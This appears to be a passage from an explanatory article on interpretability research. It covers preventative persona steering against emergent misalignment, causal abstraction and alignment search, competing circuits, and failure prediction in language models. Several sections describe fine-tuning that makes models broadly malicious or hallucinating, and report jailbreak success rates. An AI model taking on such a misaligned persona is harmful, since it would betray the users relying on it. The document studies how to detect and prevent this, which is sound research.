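Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed a nearly opposite method in 2025. A persona vector is a direction associated with a character trait, such as evil or a tendency to hallucinate. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to calculate it. A researcher asks the model $N$ questions under an "evil" system prompt and again under a helpful one, and averages the activations over each response. At a given layer, the vector is

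$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_+(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_-(q_i),$$

where $h_+(q_i)$ comes from the evil response to question $q_i$ and $h_-(q_i)$ from the helpful one. In preventative steering, the researcher adds a multiple of $e$ to the activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

Adding the evil direction during training can keep the model from learning the trait. Suppose, to simplify, that the model would fit the bad data best with 3 units of that direction. If the researcher supplies all 3, training doesn't push the weights to supply any, so the model is back at 0 when the researcher removes the added vector. If the researcher supplies 5 units, training may even push the weights 2 units the other way.

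Preventative steering is like the third part of our test because it intervenes on a component while the bad data is shaping the model. But its success is weaker evidence than success with blocking would be, because the added vector makes the bad training answers more probable. That reduces the pressure to learn them in any way, including ways that don't involve the vector. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, can also reduce emergent misalignment, and it doesn't single out a direction.

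Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering very effectively prevented emergent misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning and kept the answers coherent. But it also made the models worse at learning the narrow bad behaviour in the data, and with reinforcement learning it could stop them learning the task at all. The best method overall changed only the data, by mixing in ordinary examples, excluding refusals, to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than aligned models did. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty prevented more misalignment than preventative steering for the same loss of performance on the training task, but they did not compare it with mixing in data.

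Preventative steering has been much less successful against hallucination. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that made them hallucinate, with and without adding the hallucination vector. They also measured how often attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded, using the HarmBench benchmark. Without steering, hallucination scores were between 89% and 100%. The table shows the results with the strongest steering.

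| Model | Hallucination score with steering | Successful attacks without steering | Successful attacks with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The intervention changed refusals of harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Most of the drop in successful attacks came at weaker settings, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. If the training data caused made-up answers mainly through the hallucination vector, we would expect supplying the vector to prevent more of them. The vector may instead combine hallucination with something related to refusal. One layer may also have been the wrong place to intervene, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model, for which Tang and colleagues inferred the layer from the smaller Qwen model.

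General knowledge scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within any set of runs, so they didn't reveal the side effects. For hallucination, the side effects looked beneficial. With a vector for sycophancy, the share of attacks that succeeded against Llama rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while its result on another safety test improved. Each result comes from one training run without a confidence interval, so the small differences may be noise, but the large drops in the table probably aren't.

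### Is there one route to misalignment?

According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in independently fine-tuned models, and could use a direction from one model to suppress misalignment in another. But two models could share a direction while using different attention heads to produce it. Even if they used the same heads, those heads might have different effects in each model.

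A direction found by comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned might be a result of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting a set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then testing them against random sets of the same size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers were afterwards. This is a correlation, but it fits the view that fine-tuning uses something already in the model.

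It is less clear that fine-tuning works by strengthening one bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful training damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable. It proposes training on the bad data while adding an objective that preserves how the model answers questionnaires as various characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed intact, this damage would not be necessary for misalignment. Blocking the toxic-persona features with a penalty can't show which explanation is right by itself, because the penalty might prevent both the strengthening of a bad character and the damage to the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

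### A classifier that confused gender with profession

The most complete example of our three-part test concerns a simpler failure. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could label every training example correctly by identifying gender. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

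The classifiers used activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. To find the features behind a classifier's answers, Marks and colleagues estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. If a feature has activity $a$ and $m$ is the measure of the classifier's performance, the simplest estimate is

$$\Delta m \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

For a feature with an activity of 3 and a slope of 0.2, the predicted change from setting it to zero is −0.6. This method gives estimates for all features without a separate run for each. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope at several points between the feature's activity and zero.

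This produced a circuit of 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers looked at text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession, such as features that promote words associated with women. They set these features to zero, a method they call SHIFT, and in a second version also retrained the classifier on the same biased data with the features still set to zero. In the table, the gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means it ignored gender. The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy of the four.

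| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
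| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Training on balanced data eliminated the failure, which shows that the biased data caused it. Removing the gender features from the finished classifier also largely eliminated it, while removing random features had no effect. Retraining on the biased data without the gender features then gave almost the same accuracy as training on balanced data. This suggests that the classifier could not easily find gender elsewhere in the activations, because gender still perfectly predicted the answers in training and the classifier would probably have used it again.

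Removing 43 of the 46 features left Gemma's accuracy on profession at only 76.0%, probably because some of the removed features also helped predict profession. Retraining the classifier raised accuracy to 95.0%, so the activations still contained enough information to predict profession when the classifier could no longer rely on gender.

The choice of component mattered too. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data, which SHIFT didn't have, to choose the neurons most responsible for the gender errors. Removing one of these neurons for each feature that SHIFT removed raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy only to 41.5%, and lowered Gemma's to 5.6%. The neurons most involved in detecting gender were also useful for detecting profession. Units other than sparse autoencoder features can also work. A method that gave the classifier only a biography's similarity to a list of concepts reached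 67.7% for Pythia's worst group and 86.7% for Gemma's.

This was an easier case than emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues retrained only a linear classifier and left the language model's weights unchanged, so training couldn't create a new route for gender in the model, as it seems to have done for misalignment in Llama. People could also tell from reading examples that gender was irrelevant. Choosing features to remove would be harder for volor pri octacap, because a feature that helps the model invent a manufacturer may also help it name the real manufacturer of aspirin.

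## Whether the components found are the mechanism

Suppose a researcher turns down 20 components in a model, and it stops naming makers for medicines that don't exist. She could claim that changing these components changes the failure, that the failure is located in them, or that they carry out a particular algorithm, such as checking whether a name is familiar and declining if it isn't. These claims about control, location and algorithm each need different evidence.

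| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Changing these components changes the failure | An intervention on them, compared with interventions on random components |
| Location | The failure depends on these components and not on others | They reproduce the failure with the rest of the model disabled, and other sets of the same size do not |
| Algorithm | These components carry out particular steps | Swapping intermediate results changes the answer as those steps predict, and rival steps predict it less well |

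With suitable controls, the experiment on 20 components supports the claim that changing them can control the failure. It doesn't show that the failure is located in those components, because another 20 might have worked as well, and it doesn't test any claim about the algorithm the model uses.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language that could help researchers avoid "just-so" stories about the inside of a model. A researcher writes the algorithm as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others. The network is a causal model too, with its activations as the variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relate the two by the condition

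$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network $\mathcal{L}$, $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, and $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the outcome, or make the corresponding change in the algorithm and run it. Ordinary inputs alone can't establish the match, because many algorithms give the same answers without interventions.

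One of their examples is a small network with four numbers as input. The algorithm checks whether the first two numbers match and whether the last two match, then checks whether those two results agree. In the network, two neurons handle the first pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1).$$

The neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero when the first two numbers match, and exactly one is positive when they don't. The variable "the first two numbers match" therefore corresponds to $h_1 = h_2$, which neither neuron represents alone. If $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, then $h_1$ is already zero, so ablating only $h_1$ on that input changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that $h_1$ is not part of the mechanism.

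Researchers test a proposed match between a network and an algorithm with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm's output serves as the prediction. They run the network on a base input but replace the activations matched to one variable with those from a source input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that produce agreement.

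The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers need a way to find it. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, does this by what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis. It multiplies the activations by a matrix $R$, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and transforms back:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

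where $m$ is 1 for the coordinates to swap and 0 for the rest. In the standard version, $R$ is a rotation. The search adjusts $R$ until the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.

### The price-range task

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this method to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

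The researchers compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly. We can tell them apart by copying a value from a source prompt into a base prompt. Suppose the base prompt asks whether \$3.50 is between \$1.30 and \$8.55, and the source prompt asks whether \$7.00 is between \$6.00 and \$9.50. Both answers are "yes", but what should happen after the copy depends on the algorithm.

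| Algorithm | Value copied from the source | Predicted answer after the swap | Best IIA in Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower bound, then settle the rest | Amount is above the lower bound | Yes | 0.90 |
| Check each bound, then combine | Amount is above the lower bound and below the upper bound | Yes | 0.86 |
| Compare the distance from the midpoint with half the range | Midpoint of \$7.75 | No | 0.70 |
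| Pass on the whole range, then compare | Range of \$6.00 to \$9.50 | No | 0.72 |

Under the midpoint algorithm, the answer should change to "no", because \$3.50 is \$4.25 from the new midpoint and half the width of the base range is about \$3.63. With random rotations, IIA was about 0.50 for the two algorithms that check bounds and 0.60 for the other two. The bound-checking algorithms therefore did much better, both in absolute terms and relative to chance.

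Some swaps can show whether a direction carries more than the final answer. Suppose the base amount is \$9.50 with a range of \$1.30 to \$8.55, and the source amount is \$1.00 with a range of \$2.00 to \$7.00. Alpaca should answer "no" to both. But the base amount is above its lower bound and the source amount is below its upper bound, so copying only "below the upper bound" into the base should produce "yes". A direction that carried only the final answer would carry "no" in both runs, so copying it couldn't produce this change.

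The reported scores are the best over several layers, many token positions and three training runs, so they are somewhat inflated. The transfer tests are better evidence. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment for the lower bound using one price range, then applied it unchanged to another, and its best IIA stayed at about 0.95. For the algorithm that checks both bounds, the best IIA was 0.83 both when they inserted irrelevant text before the instructions and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

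They also ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights. IIA reached 0.69 at some positions, about what always giving the most common answer would score, and fell to zero in all the transfer tests. In Alpaca, IIA was 0.71 on 1,000 questions that the model normally got wrong, which suggests that the model uses at least some of the same variables when it fails.

The experiment supports a claim about the algorithm the network implements, but two algorithms passed the test. They are compatible, because the one that checks the lower bound doesn't specify how the network handles the upper bound. Wu and colleagues accept that even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) might identify only one of several correct abstractions.

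A perfect score can also hide finer structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal". But the supposed entailment variable could be split into parts representing the identity of each word. The network may therefore have stored which words it had seen and computed their relation later.

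### When the mapping does the work

DAS usually allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction permits much more complicated mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the mapping is unrestricted, essentially any network can match any algorithm for a task it solves.

The theorem holds under five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. The activations at every layer must identify the exact input, and for every possible answer, some setting of those activations must produce it. The network's layers must be able to match the order of the algorithm's steps, and the network must solve the task.

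The proof relies on the mapping being unrestricted. Activations that identify the exact input contain enough information to calculate any variable, including one the network never uses. When a researcher swaps that variable, a sufficiently complicated mapping can produce new activations that make the remaining layers give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. So if a model correctly declined to answer a question about volor pri octacap, someone could match it to an algorithm that looks the name up in a register of drugs, even if the model did no such lookup.

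Sutter, Minder and colleagues learned such mappings in practice, even for models that couldn't do the task. They used sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", which should continue with "Anna". Pythia models with 31 and 70 million parameters failed to learn this, and models with random weights couldn't do it either. Non-linear mappings still achieved perfect IIA on the random models. For the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The scores of linear mappings followed the model's ability much more closely.

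One reply is to allow only linear mappings. The general proof then no longer applies, but this restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that some networks don't. The linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that the linear results support linear storage here, but say they can't formally justify this.

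Testing on different inputs is a better safeguard. A mapping they trained on one set of names had low IIA when tested on another. They regard the mapping in their theorem as an extreme case of overfitting, since it needs perfect information about the activations and the network. But their learned mappings worked on unseen sentences when the names had appeared in training, so an ordinary held-out test isn't always hard enough.

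Geiger and colleagues relate this to an older debate among philosophers, who noticed that far too many objects count as computers if we may pair physical states with computational states however we like. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about which mappings to allow are best approached through generalisation and prediction.

Their work also contains a neat example of how relabelling can change the apparent algorithm. Consider two programs for the four-number task:

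- **The comparing program** checks each pair for a match, then checks whether the two results agree.
- **The direct program** calculates the final answer in one step. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses this record.

The direct program's two values determine the comparing program's two values, and vice versa, so with suitable relabelling each program is an exact translation of the other. Changing "the first pair matches" in the comparing program corresponds to changing both the unused record and the final answer in the direct program. Whether the record counts as part of the mechanism therefore depends on which interventions we count as changing a single variable.

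### Dormant and borrowed paths

Even a linear intervention can affect the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues raised this objection to patching along a chosen direction.

Let $u$ be a direction that is $-1$ for familiar drug names and $+1$ for unfamiliar ones, but that later layers ignore. Let $w$ be a direction that would make the model decline to answer, but that stays at 0 on every real input. The two are at right angles and have length 1. A researcher patches a familiar name's run with activity from an unfamiliar name's run, along the direction

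$$v = \frac{u + w}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The runs differ by $2u$, and the part of this difference that lies along $v$ is

$$(2u \cdot v)\,v = \sqrt{2}\,v = u + w.$$

The patch therefore raises $w$ from 0 to 1, and the model declines, but only because the intervention has created a connection between $u$ and $w$. Patching either one alone would do nothing, because later layers don't use $u$, and $w$ has the same value in both runs. The result could be mistaken for evidence that $v$ carries the signal the model uses to mark a name as unfamiliar.

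Zhengxuan Wu, who led the Alpaca study, and several colleagues replied that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network ignores. Atticus Geiger was an author of both the original paper and the reply. Their point seems right, since a learned direction could easily include some ignored activity alongside the part that matters. But researchers still need to check whether the part that changes the answer also varies in ordinary runs.

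That check isn't always enough. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in which the model does use the direction that changes the answer. English verbs agree with the number of their subject, so a language model may have a direction that makes "is" or "are" more likely. Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections, would not change the model's behavior. Yet a direction halfway between the verb direction and the neuron's can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

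The paper found "parasite features" in pretrained models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The mappings were linear, though slightly more flexible than the rotations DAS normally uses. The paper concludes that a faithful feature must match the algorithm under intervention, but that matching isn't enough to show a feature is faithful.

The same mistake could easily occur with invented medicines. Suppose one direction separates long names from short ones and another makes the model decline. An intervention that combines them could suggest that the model declines because a name is long. A researcher should test the two directions separately, and check whether activation along the refusal direction differs between long and short names without intervention. If it doesn't, the intervention probably created the link between name length and refusal.

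### Several circuits for one behaviour

Apart from the question of whether a proposed match is real, several matches may be equally good. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several circuits can reproduce one behaviour and several algorithms can align with the same network.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish given our ways of interacting with the model. The evidence may identify the class without identifying the hypothesis within it. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, but looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up does not, and better statistical analysis of those observations wouldn't help.

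According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A separate alignment has to assign each variable to its own block of the network. Correlated components, such as the H-Neurons and their neighbours, make this assignment harder.

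Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest examples of competing circuits in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They ran automated search methods repeatedly on different prompts and compared the results with published circuits. On the task of naming the recipient, one method found 30 different circuits in GPT-2 small, each with 963 connections. On average, these circuits gave the same answer as the whole model on 98.07% of new prompts, compared with 99.00% for the published circuit. On a task that requires a later year to follow an earlier one, 30 different circuits from the same method averaged 99.70%, compared with 99.67% for the published circuit.

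The results show that near-perfect agreement isn't enough to identify the exact set of connections the model relies on. There may not be 30 separate mechanisms, though, since these circuits may share most of their connections.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between circuits by their faithfulness, or how closely a circuit run alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour. To run a circuit alone, they ablate every connection outside it, replacing the original activity with activity from another prompt (resampling), an average or zero. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) notes that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

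Geng and colleagues tested whether the faithfulness score identifies the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the whole model's. On another 100 prompts, always using resampling, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model or, for the task about years, how often it gave a later year. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second set.

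They tested four search methods on four tasks in pretrained models: naming a recipient, choosing a later year, completing documentation for Python code, and forming acronyms. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of connections from gradients, ACDC removes connections step by step, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the average loss from following the wrong ranking.

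| Search method | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59 points) | 44.1% (4.07 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10 points) | 46.2% (1.54 points) | 37.6% (1.44 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87 points) | 25.2% (1.26 points) | 39.9% (1.40 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96 points) | 18.8% (4.25 points) | 42.9% (11.75 points) |

Most of the losses are small. With 100 test prompts, a one-point loss means a different result on a single prompt, so chance differences between the two sets of prompts must explain some of the misranking. The measures can also disagree, because output probabilities can get closer to the original while the top answer changes. The higher rates for averages and zeros are partly due to judging every circuit by resampling.

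Larger errors also occur. In a separate experiment on the same four tasks, Geng and colleagues edited the published circuits without changing their size. They found 2,879 misranked pairs under resampling, and in 333 of them the higher-ranked circuit was at least five points worse. When they replaced signals with zeros in the task about years, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, slightly worse than chance, with an average loss of more than 25 points.

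One explanation for the misranking of circuits is that the test changes how their components behave, because it replaces the signals they normally receive from the rest of the model. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's usual behaviour less well than a lower-scoring circuit does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error also appeared on new prompts, then restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used for the search and on held-out prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the restorable groups of connections was enough.

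This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem. But the search tried up to 50 combinations for each pair, and the restored signals may supply information that a circuit couldn't compute. A useful control would measure how often the same search can overturn a correct ranking.

In this study, a "better" circuit is one that is better at reproducing answers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can do this without being the actual mechanism. Their results therefore show that the standard score can fail at judging how well a circuit reproduces answers, which is an easier task than identifying the mechanism. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard. The one for Python documentation gave the whole model's answer on only 34% of prompts, and circuits from Edge-SP averaged 37.19%.

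### Locating a fact and editing it

A claim about where a model stores a fact seems most useful to someone who wants to correct that fact. If the fact is stored in a particular layer, that layer should be the best place to change it. Researchers have looked for such layers with causal tracing, in which they disrupt the model's processing of a name, restore the original activity at one place, and check whether the model produces the fact again.

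In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues compared causal tracing with attempts to edit facts by changing the weights of individual layers. They found that the layers where tracing located a fact did not predict the layers where editing it would work. The result surprised many researchers because tracing had been part of the argument for editing models' middle layers.

Tracing identifies where restoring activity is enough to bring back an existing answer, while editing tests where changing the weights can produce a new one. An edit can change the answer at a layer that information passes through, even if the fact is stored elsewhere. The success or failure of an edit therefore doesn't show whether the edited layer stored the fact.

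Component findings can still be useful for repairs, despite Hase and colleagues' result. Seth and colleagues describe later work that uses knowledge of mechanisms to edit models and make them forget information, as well as audits that check whether methods for selecting neurons find the ones responsible for a behaviour. The earlier gender classifier example also shows that the choice of component can matter a great deal. But each repair needs its own test, because a good score for locating a behaviour doesn't show that the repair will work.

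### Which claims survive

Finding other components that also control a failure barely weakens the claim that the first ones do. If turning down a set of neurons makes a model stop inventing drug makers without harming its other answers, that result stands even if another set works equally well. The other sets do matter to a developer who plans to train the model further, because the failure could return by a different route, as misalignment did when researchers blocked features in Llama 3.1 8B.

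We can still make weaker claims about where a behaviour is located. If 30 circuits reproduced a model's invented answers equally well, and all of them included head A but only half included head B, we would have reason to think that A matters to the behaviour and that B is unnecessary for it, or at least for passing the test. Even the conclusion about A would be provisional if all the circuits came from one search method, because that method might favour the same components every time.

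A claim about a model's algorithm is safest when it holds for every algorithm that fits the results. In the price-range task, both successful algorithms compare the amount with the lower bound, so we can be fairly confident that Alpaca does too, even without knowing exactly how it handles the upper bound. Where the algorithms differ, researchers need an input or a swap for which they predict different outcomes.

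Given the invented medicine volor pri octacap, one algorithm might check whether the name is familiar, and another might check whether the medicine exists. A test with only famous and invented medicines can't distinguish them, because the familiar names in it are exactly the real ones. Adding obscure real drugs to the test could distinguish them. If the component that triggers a refusal is as active for those drugs as for volor pri octacap, it is probably responding to unfamiliarity, and calling it a detector of nonexistent medicines would be wrong.

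## Predicting failures on new inputs from components

Suppose researchers use questions worded like "Who manufactures the medicine volor pri octacap?" to find a component that seems to detect whether a drug's name is familiar to the model. A pharmacist then writes to the model in Spanish, asking which company to contact about side effects in a patient taking octacap. If the finding generalises, the component's activity should help predict whether the model will invent a company.

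When the wording or language of the questions changes, a signal from a step the model needs should still predict errors, but a signal that only coincided with errors on the original questions may not.

### Five tasks and their variations

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They took algorithms that earlier studies had proposed for five tasks, located each algorithm's main variable in the model with distributed alignment search, and used that variable to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

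| Task | What the model must do | Variable | Changes to the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence about giving | Whether that name came first or second | Chinese names; a rephrased question |
| Price range | Say whether an amount is within a range | Above the lower bound; below the upper bound | Another currency symbol; typos |
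| Cities | Name a city's country | The country | Japanese field names; example cities all from one country |
| Exam questions | Choose the right option | The position of the chosen option | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option claiming that A is correct |
| Harry Potter | Avoid naming the book a passage comes from | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a rephrased question |

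The Harry Potter task uses a benchmark about "unlearning", but the model still knew the books and was only instructed to pretend that it didn't. An answer counted as wrong if it revealed the title or author.

Huang and colleagues chose changes that kept the task the same but made the model less accurate. The drop ranged from one percentage point for longer Harry Potter passages to 27 points for the rephrased question about names. They then built test sets in which half of the model's answers were right, and scored each prediction method by AUROC.

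### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model reached its answer through the known variable. The researcher starts with familiar questions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that the model answers correctly. For a new question $x$, she copies the variable's activity, $v(x)$, into the model's run on each familiar question. The score is the share of runs that give the answer the algorithm predicts:

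$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathcal{M}(b_i;\, V \leftarrow v(x)) = \hat{y}_i\big].$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the algorithm's output on $b_i$ when its variable is set to the value implied by the model's answer to $x$. A second version uses the probability of the predicted answer instead of counting matches. Neither version requires the correct answer to $x$.

Suppose a prompt gives two cities in Suriname as examples and then asks about Kyoto, and the model answers "Suriname". The researcher copies the country variable from this run into ten runs about other cities. If all ten then answer "Japan", the variable held the right country and something else in the prompt overrode it. The score is 0, so she predicts an error. But if the model had learned that Kyoto is in Suriname, all ten runs would answer "Suriname" and the score would be 1. The method detects answers that the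 usual mechanism didn't produce, so it misses false beliefs that pass through that mechanism.

Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't need the extra runs. The researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar questions to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". On a new question, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 for "first" suggests that the model has computed the variable clearly, whereas 0.55 suggests that it hasn't. The score doesn't measure whether the value is right.

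Huang and colleagues compared both methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to the words of its answer) and with probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual probe reads activations at the last token of the prompt, a position researchers choose by convention rather than on causal evidence. The table gives the AUROC for each familiar setting and for seven of the ten changed ones.

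| Setting | Confidence in first tokens | Probe at last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Price range, familiar | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Price range, another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities, familiar | 0.796 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
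| Cities, Japanese field names | 0.874 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.693 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.626 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

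On familiar questions, the ordinary probe did almost as well as counterfactual simulation, averaging 0.88 compared with 0.90. When the inputs shifted, the probe's average over ten settings fell to 0.71, and counterfactual simulation did best in eight of them. One exception was longer Harry Potter passages, where predictions based on the model's confidence in the words that stated its answer scored 0.931.

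Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. They do not say whether this is relative or in percentage points, but it is probably in points. The best single baseline, confidence in the first tokens, averages 0.723 over the ten changed settings. A gain of 13.84 points would raise that to 0.86, and a relative gain of 13.84% would raise it to 0.82. The seven results for counterfactual simulation in the table average 0.88, which is closer to 0.86.

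Value probing averaged about 0.75 under distribution shift, only slightly better than confidence. It did worst on cities, perhaps because the variable can take 158 values there.

### How much the causal evidence contributes

Unlike an ordinary probe, counterfactual simulation uses a variable chosen by intervention and intervenes again on every new question. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes on the causal variables, which lets us partly separate the effects of these two differences. On the exam and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable was at the last token, so the probe on that variable and the probe at the last token scored almost the same. In the six changed settings of the other three tasks, the probe on the causal variable averaged 0.81 and the probe at the last token averaged 0.70. Choosing the component by its causal role therefore seems to help a good deal, even without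 further intervention.

However, some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, so a causal role isn't enough for good prediction. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. For example, a component that reads the letters of "octacap" might be essential to every answer about octacap, yet equally active in correct and incorrect answers.

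Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also grew as the questions became harder for the model. When the example cities were all in Vietnam, the model was 89% accurate, confidence scored 0.903, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.932. When they were all in Suriname, the model was 72% accurate, confidence scored 0.693, and counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

It isn't clear how this would change with larger models. On familiar questions about cities, confidence reached 0.898 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after an adjustment to its probabilities, but Huang and colleagues did not have the compute to run counterfactual simulation on that model.

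### What the method needs to know in advance

Counterfactual simulation depends on a good account of how the model does the task. The exam questions cover 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they were known to share was the choice of a multiple-choice option. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly worse than confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues argue that even partial knowledge helps, and the result with the misleading option supports this, but the gain was only 0.04.

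The tasks are also narrow, each with a fixed template, a short list of possible mistakes and a clear right answer. Huang and colleagues excluded responses that didn't fit, including "not a valid city", which is the kind of response we would want for volor pri octacap. The balanced test sets make prediction look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose a method flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and the model is wrong 4% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 32 wrong and 192 right, so six of every seven warnings would be false.

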